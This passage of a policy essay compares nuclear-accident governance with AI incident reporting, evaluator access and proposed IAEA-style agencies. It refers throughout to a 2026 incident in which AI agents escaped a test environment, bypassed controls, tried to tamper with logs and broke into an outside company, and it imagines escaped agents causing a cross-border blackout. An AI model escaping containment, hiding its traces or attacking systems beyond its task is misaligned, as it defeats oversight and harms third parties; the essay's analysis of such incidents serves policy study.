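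These arrangements are stronger than the IAEA's nuclear reviews in one way, because an evaluator who is there all year can see things that an OSART team, which leaves after a few weeks, would miss. But a company can decline to renew a contract, and evaluators who hope to keep their access may hesitate to write a damaging report. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners have access by law, so a bank cannot send them away.

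The contracts also cover only companies that agree to them. The Decoder reported that METR had urged all AI companies at the end of July to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the most serious ones. A developer that refuses does not break any promise. If the least careful developers are the least likely to invite evaluators, AI will have the same gap as the voluntary nuclear reviews.

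### Reporting duties already in law

Legislators in Europe and the United States had written incident reporting rules for AI before the events of 2026. The table lists the rules for developers of the most capable models. The 10²⁶ operations in its second row refer to the computation used to train a model.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act of 2024, with a voluntary code of practice | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 | RAISE Act of 2025 |
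| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers of such models |
| In effect | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| To whom | The European Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
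| How fast | "Without undue delay"; the code allows two to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Duty to tell governments elsewhere | None outside the EU | None | None |
| Outside review | The Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so | Developers describe any use they make of outside evaluators | No compulsory evaluation |
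| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, postponing the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties in the table, which apply to the underlying models, stayed in force.

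It is doubtful that these laws required OpenAI to report the July break-in. California's law covers four kinds of incident. Two must involve a death or an injury, and a third must involve harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than a billion dollars of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI's agents bypassed its controls and tried to tamper with logs, so they may have met part of this description. The developer is the first to judge whether they made a catastrophe more likely, just as the government judges first under the 1986 convention.

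European law sets a more precise reporting deadline. Under the code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. But the Act regulates models on the European market, and it is unclear how far it covers an experimental model that the developer uses only in its own laboratory. The Commission also had no power to fine these companies until three weeks after the break-in.

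None of the three laws requires anyone to warn a foreign government. California can pass a report to the federal government but has no duty to send it to France or Barbados. In Europe a report may reach the national authorities of several member states, so the EU is the only place where a reporting duty already works across borders. A bank in Barbados would probably learn about an attack by an AI agent from its own security staff or from the news.

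The EU also has the strongest review powers. The Commission can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to examine it, and fine a company that refuses. No international body has had comparable power over a nuclear power plant built without its help. American companies are subject to the Commission's power because they sell to Europeans, which gives the EU the same kind of leverage that the FAA has in aviation. Because the power applies to companies and not to governments, the companies' home countries may find it easier to tolerate.

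### What the incidents caused

The clearest effects were domestic. California opened its inquiry because of the break-in and centred the lawsuit on it. METR and Redwood would not have investigated without the break-in. Both companies also changed their own practices. OpenAI tightened its test isolation and monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic filter that stops a model and alerts a human when the model tries to escape a test environment, and in October the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Nuclear operators responded similarly after Fukushima.

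Norway and Finland's call refers to recent cases of AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", so the incidents evidently influenced it. They probably influenced the Paris Call too, since it covers "AI control incidents" and shutting models down during internal use. But both texts also draw on older work. The Paris Call names several predecessors, including the safety commitments AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, and its plans for testing and common standards would make sense without the break-in. The contracts with evaluators are also only partly new. METR had documented dozens of incidents at the major AI companies in an earlier report, so it was working with them before July, but neither company had announced outside access on this scale.

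The incidents had less influence on the UN's call than on the other international responses. AFP's *UN Chief Urges Global Oversight of AI* (2026) shows that Guterres was asking for the same thing on 6 July, a day before the start of the period that METR and Redwood investigated. The UN had created its scientific panel on AI and its yearly dialogue between governments in 2025. The incidents made the call more urgent. On 23 September Guterres warned the Security Council against "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026)), and by November he had set a deadline.

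The binding duties to report, in Europe and California, were all in force before the break-in, and New York had already passed its law. By early December, almost five months after the break-in, no response to it had required any government to tell another about an AI incident. Governments adopted a treaty on reporting just five months after Chernobyl, but they were responding to far more damage.

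## What the nuclear record predicts for AI

The incidents of 2026 did too little harm to show how governments would respond to an AI disaster, but how they responded to Chernobyl and Fukushima gives some idea. The predictions below apply after an AI system has done serious harm in three or more countries, causing deaths or at least $1 billion of damage in total, and the developer or its government has accepted that the system was the main cause. The deadlines run from that admission unless the table gives a different starting point, because governments can hardly negotiate while they still dispute the cause.

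### Five predictions

The confidence figures are judgements. They start from two reactor accidents and allow for the ways in which AI differs from nuclear power.

| Prediction | Deadline | Confidence | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments agree to report AI incidents to one another, with military systems exempt | One year | 55% | At least 40 states, including the United States or China, adopt a text with a defence exemption |
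| A treaty sets general duties for the safety of advanced AI | Six years | 45% | It opens for signature to all states and sets no numerical limits |
| The states with the most advanced developers lead the resistance to compulsory international review | Two years | 85% | The United States or China publicly rejects a proposal, or a draft that required reviews comes to "encourage" them |
| Outside review becomes compulsory in a regional bloc before it does worldwide | Six years | 75% | A bloc obliges developers to admit evaluators even to models they use only internally |
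| States that try to make an AI agreement stricter get a non-binding declaration | Three years after they propose it | 60%, if anyone tries | The sponsors withdraw a binding text and the same meeting adopts a declaration |

Governments give up little by accepting a duty to notify, but after Chernobyl they had the IAEA to host the drafting, and AI has no organisation of that standing. A legally binding agreement on AI incidents within a year therefore has perhaps a 30% chance, and a political agreement is more likely.

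The first prediction is more likely to be right about the military exemption than about the rest. The nuclear-weapon states kept weapons out of the 1986 convention, and the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI and human rights leaves out national defence. The exemption would matter more for AI because the same model can write software for a bank or an army, whereas a reactor and a warhead are different objects. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November that the line between civilian and military uses was blurring, Xinhua reported.

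The second prediction has a six-year window because general treaties are slow even when governments feel some urgency. The Convention on Nuclear Safety came eight years after Chernobyl. In December 2021, members of the World Health Organization decided to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which they adopted in May 2025 without the United States. The Council of Europe treaty doesn't count towards this prediction because it deals mainly with human rights and democracy rather than the safety of advanced models.

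The most confident prediction is resistance to compulsory review, because the United States opposed it for reactors in 1986 and 2011, and China also opposed it in 2011. This prediction might fail if AI developers lobby Washington to accept such review because they would rather face one international reviewer than many national ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have called for greater oversight, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. The Brussels Times reported that executives linked to both companies and to SpaceX have also urged a slowdown in AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

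The nuclear record supports the fourth prediction for reviews but not for accident notification, where the worldwide convention came fifteen months before the European Community's own decision. The European Union already has an AI law, so if it acts first again, that will be weak evidence that AI is following the nuclear pattern.

The last prediction depends mostly on one case, the Swiss amendment. The prediction could easily be wrong if the drafters of an AI treaty choose a less demanding amendment procedure, like the one that let governments make shipping audits compulsory.

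If the predictions were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about 9%, even assuming that someone proposes a stricter text. A full repeat of the nuclear sequence is therefore unlikely.

### Where AI rules could go further

An AI agreement would have to bind only a few companies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) thinks regulators could concentrate on the five to ten largest. The supply chain for AI chips also has few manufacturers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three, according to Belfield, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between six and 59 worldwide.

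The leading AI developers are concentrated in a few countries, which makes a rule easier to negotiate and check but also makes it depend more on each of those countries' governments joining. In 1986, a nuclear treaty without Britain, France and the United States would still have covered about half of the world's reactors. An AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the leading developers.

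The Swiss amendment failed over what to do about old reactors that would run for decades. AI has less of this problem, because developers usually replace their leading models within a year or so. Within perhaps two years, a rule for new models would cover most of the models people use, and nobody would have to rebuild old ones. The rule would burden developers with models still in development, since a delay of a few months could let a competitor get ahead. Some old models would stay in use whatever the rule required, because developers can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

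Supporters of AI rules may also have more to withhold from countries that refuse them. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a state could import the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of AI. Supporters of compulsory nuclear reviews had no such threat. However, American companies design most of these chips, so the agreement would put pressure on nearly every country except the United States, which has the most leading AI developers. China is building its own chips to escape this kind of pressure. The Netherlands, which signed the Paris Call, has the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but it would have to use that position against the United States, a close ally.

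The chip plan also assumes that better models will keep needing more computing power. Belfield accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if developers significantly improved their algorithms. They have made many such improvements, so a fixed threshold such as 10²⁶ operations covers a smaller share of the capable models over time. Access to customers is a more durable form of pressure, because a company wants to sell its models no matter how little it spent training them.

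### Where they could fall short

American and Soviet reactors did not compete for customers, and neither country lost anything when the other made its plants safer. AI developers, by contrast, compete for customers, investors and staff, and their governments also want the technology for their armed forces. An evaluator inside an AI laboratory would see information that a rival company or a foreign intelligence service would want. Nuclear reviewers also saw confidential material, but knowing how a plant trained its operators gave nobody a commercial lead.

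Governments also lack agreed standards for AI. In 1986 the IAEA had 60 documents on how to build and run a nuclear power plant. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) shows that even the definition of an AI incident is unsettled. The AI Incident Database includes an "alleged harm or near harm event", while another tracker, AIAAIC, requires that the event become public. A break-in that a company kept secret would meet the first definition but not the second. Recent laws tend to use narrower categories based on harm.

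*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) makes a proposal that would avoid some of these arguments. Developers would prepare a "national security case" for a system and report any event that weakens a claim in it. If OpenAI had claimed that its test environment was secure, it would have had to report the July escape whether or not anyone was hurt. The scheme would be national, but it has the same advantage as the trigger that Italy, Austria and Switzerland wanted in 1986. A developer knows what it has claimed, so it can more easily tell when it must report.

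Harm from AI is also harder to trace than fallout. Scientists could link the ruthenium cloud of 2017 to the southern Urals without Russia's help. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it may be unclear whether to attribute an incident to an AI system or to its user, owner or manufacturer. It cites a count of 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 (57%) of which involved malicious actors. After a disaster, the developer's government could say, often correctly, that criminals had misused a sound product.

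Tracing an ordinary cyberattack can take months. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies in dozens of countries and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. The American and British governments did not formally blame Russia until almost eight months later, and no treaty followed. AI incidents may be easier to investigate when the model runs on its developer's computers. METR and Redwood, for example, could read what OpenAI's agents had written to one another. But the developer holds those records, and it has none for a model that someone else has downloaded.

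The officials who would have to draft an agreement have not worked together for long. The IAEA was 29 years old when Chernobyl exploded, but governments began setting up AI safety institutes only in 2023. Within two years the British and American institutes had been renamed, as *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) recounts, and the 2025 summit had replaced "safety" with "action" in its name. Many attendees thought the summit was closer to a trade show. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. The UN's scientific panel had warned in June that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Neither the Dialogue nor the panel has experience of drafting a technical treaty in a crisis.

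### Whether a disaster would bring binding rules

The computer scientist Stuart Russell reports that some heads of AI companies think a Chernobyl-scale disaster may be the best case, because it might finally push governments to regulate (Madhyamam, *AI guru Stuart Russell warns of a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster without regulation*). Russell wants governments to act before such a disaster. In February 2026 he called it "a total dereliction of duty" for them to let companies gamble with everyone's lives (Fortune, 2026).

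Chernobyl gives little support to the executives' hope. It led quickly to changes in national policy and a duty to report accidents, but not to binding standards or inspections. A comparable AI disaster would probably bring strict laws in some countries well before an enforceable international rule.

*Architecture Without an Architect* casts more doubt on the idea that danger leads to action. It identifies the lack of "red lines", especially for AI that people could not control or contain, as the main gap in global governance. It cites climate change as a warning, because governments still struggle to act even though scientists broadly agree about the problem. Climate change is slow, though, and a sudden disaster may have more political effect. Nuclear accidents are a closer comparison, and they suggest the doubt is justified for compulsory review but too strong for notification.

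Basing the strictness of the rules on incidents creates further problems. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers how states might later relax a treaty restricting AI development. If they treated a lack of incidents as a reason to relax it, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. A period without incidents would also be weak evidence that relaxing the treaty was safe, because it would show only that AI had been safe under the restrictions.

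Other authors want governments to agree on rules before a disaster. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, calls for a ban on AI that far exceeds human abilities. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argue that the world has governed dangers such as nuclear weapons and infectious diseases before and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü led the agency that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Middle East Monitor's opinion article *Don't wait for the blackout* (2026), published the day after the Paris Call, makes the same plea in its title.

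Campaigners and researchers have written several draft international agreements on AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews them, including one by Tolga Bilge for an international safety commission and another by Miotti and Akash Wasil for a UN treaty banning dangerous AI. It recommends a conditional treaty, in which most duties would apply only once a stated condition was met. This could help governments that disagree about how near the danger is, because they could sign now and have few duties until then.

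The ozone treaties are the best evidence for preparing early. Governments signed a framework convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. They agreed on binding limits in September 1987, helped by the prospect of substitutes for the harmful chemicals and by a threat to restrict trade with countries that did not join. But a finished text needs that kind of support, as the failure of the Swiss amendment showed.

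Governments can also prepare in ways more modest than a treaty. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) addresses when an incident should become an international matter, and draws on rules from other fields. EU financial regulation counts related computer failures together when they share a root cause. International aviation rules require investigations of near misses, without assigning blame. Governments could adopt criteria like these without deciding what to do about the most powerful models, so this is the kind of preparation they are most likely to finish in time.

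Some experts think an international review body would be a mistake, or at least a distraction. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in AI Frontiers, argues that nuclear comparisons raise expectations too high and draw attention away from practical rules for each sector. Afina and Lewis had already complained in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) that the comparison was distorting the debate. Sector rules suit AI in cars or medical devices, which already have regulators, but they would have done little about the July break-in, because the agents belonged to a developer of general-purpose AI, which was still testing them.

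Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026). He doubted that anyone could put developments in Russia, China and the United States "in one bag" and claim to govern them. He preferred common criteria and direct work with the leading companies to obtain certain minimum guarantees. As president of the 2015 conference on the Swiss amendment, Grossi had also settled for what every state would accept. The interview appeared on 7 July, the first day of the period that METR and Redwood later investigated, so he was not responding to the break-in.

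### Agencies modelled on the IAEA

Many proposals would create an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has held up the IAEA as a guide, according to AI Frontiers. But the agency's admirers often confuse its safeguards inspections, which are compulsory, with the work of its safety teams, which need an invitation.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) credits the IAEA's nuclear safety work with "rigorous inspections" and offers it as a blueprint for AI. The paper also cites the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which does not provide for inspections. Belfield writes that the IAEA monitors power plant safety to make sure that companies and states comply with agreed rules, but the agency has no general power to do that.

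Safeguards inspections and safety reviews would catch different problems in AI. Inspectors modelled on nuclear safeguards would look for hidden data centres and undeclared training runs, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from one of the best-known laboratories in the world. To prevent that attack, someone would have had to examine how the laboratory isolated its tests. Governments refused to make this kind of review compulsory for reactors.

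The table shows which functions some of the proposals would copy. *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (Cha, 2024) is unusual in starting from the IAEA's safety rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by the researcher Robinson for an agency convened by the UN. The United States and China would set up an initial form of the agency by 2028.

| Proposal | Functions it would have | Nuclear counterpart |
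|---|---|---|
| Belfield's International AI Agency | Set standards, monitor and inspect, and promote research and shared access | Safeguards and technical aid |
| The UN-convened agency in *The Open-Weight Paradox* | Oversee AI as part of a "Grand Bargain" on collaboration | The exchange of inspections for technology in the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| *Advancing a Global Framework* | Inspect, give technical help and assess risks | Safeguards, aid and peer review combined |
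| Miotti and Wasil's treaty body | Monitor, enforce and do research | Mainly safeguards |
| Cha's framework | Regulate safety | IAEA safety standards |

Belfield gives the most detail on how an agency might grow. National safety institutes would first test new models, then agree on common methods, which governments could adopt as standards at AI summits. The agency would start by checking whether companies had published what they promised, and only later audit data centres. The IAEA's safeguards also began with a narrow scope, covering only research reactors and small power reactors.

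According to Belfield, critics of such an agency mainly argue that states do not agree on the risk, that AI is software and harder to control than uranium, and that the IAEA has itself failed. Belfield replies that testing will produce evidence about the risk, that training the largest models requires huge and visible data centres, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. The second reply works for training but not for finished models, which people can copy like any other file. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy makes a similar point in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), where he calls an AI version of the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control.

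Measurement is another weak point. Safeguards inspectors can weigh and count nuclear material, but AI capabilities "have no equivalent", according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The paper warns that an AI agency could copy the IAEA's form without the knowledge that makes IAEA inspections work. Non-nuclear states have long objected that the five permanent members of the Security Council keep weapons they deny to others. An AI agency that let American and Chinese companies train models it forbade elsewhere would face the same complaint.

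Compulsory inspection would not end disputes either. An article in Lawfare examines how the IAEA and the chemical weapons agency coped with challenges in Iran, Syria and Russia, and concludes that any equivalent agency for AI must plan for similar ones.

The record of compulsory audits supports a different design, which Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. An organisation would certify countries instead of inspecting companies, as ICAO does in aviation. Governments have accepted this kind of audit, and the design would leave national regulators in charge, but it would depend on other countries refusing to trade with those that failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that several authors would mix functions from ICAO, the IAEA and other bodies. A mixed design could audit countries for safety and inspect only the largest data centres, though the inspections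 would meet most of the resistance.

### A hypothetical blackout

Suppose an American company is testing whether a new model can find faults in industrial software. Some of its agents escape the test environment and break into a firm that supplies control software for electricity networks. They alter an update, which then cuts off power in parts of Portugal, Morocco and Chile. Seventy people die, and the damage comes to $2 billion.

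The three network operators treat the failures as separate until Tuesday of the first week, when they find the same faulty update. Most officials suspect criminals or a hostile state. If the governments had agreed to add together incidents with a common cause, they would have had a reason to share information sooner.

On Wednesday the company finds traces of its agents in its own records. Europe's code of practice gives it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Its lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers a model it never released in Europe, but it reports anyway, so Portugal hears through the European Commission on Friday. Nobody is required to tell Morocco or Chile, which find out on Saturday when the company publicly admits what happened. The deadlines for the predictions are counted from that day.

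Six months later, negotiators have nearly finished an agreement on reporting AI incidents. They argue longest over who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. The American delegation wants to leave this to the developer's own government. Portugal proposes that a developer must also report whenever it shuts down a model to stop it from acting, which would not require anyone to estimate the danger abroad. If the negotiations go as they did in 1986, the final text will omit Portugal's proposal and exempt military systems.

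Portugal, Morocco and Chile also want to give foreign evaluators a right to enter AI laboratories. The United States offers visits by invitation. The draft says states "should encourage" their developers to accept such visits.

The victims file claims in American courts. They are better placed than the farmers who lost crops after Chernobyl, because they can sue a rich company instead of a foreign government. A large settlement could change how developers run their tests before the agreement does.

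Events are most likely to depart from the nuclear pattern if customer governments act together. For example, the European Union, Brazil and India might suspend the company's sales until outside experts had checked its test environments. The company could accept within weeks, and its home government would then find it harder to resist a review the company had already allowed. Similar pressure led Thailand to overhaul its aviation authority after other governments restricted its airlines. A suspension by smaller markets alone, such as Portugal, Morocco and Chile, would probably achieve much less.

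**Four years later,** the company has long since retired the model, so nobody is arguing about the cost of upgrading it. The European Union requires developers that sell there to give evaluators access to their models, including those used only internally. Governments are still negotiating a worldwide treaty of general duties. A group led by Portugal has tried to add compulsory review to the reporting agreement, but the other parties have offered a declaration instead.

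By then, people can download models that are as good at breaking into industrial software as the one that caused the blackout. Most of them work outside the laboratories that the evaluators visit. After Chernobyl, governments knew where every reactor of that type stood and could press for repairs one plant at a time. Four years after the blackout, governments would also need to protect the electricity networks themselves, no matter who was running the model.
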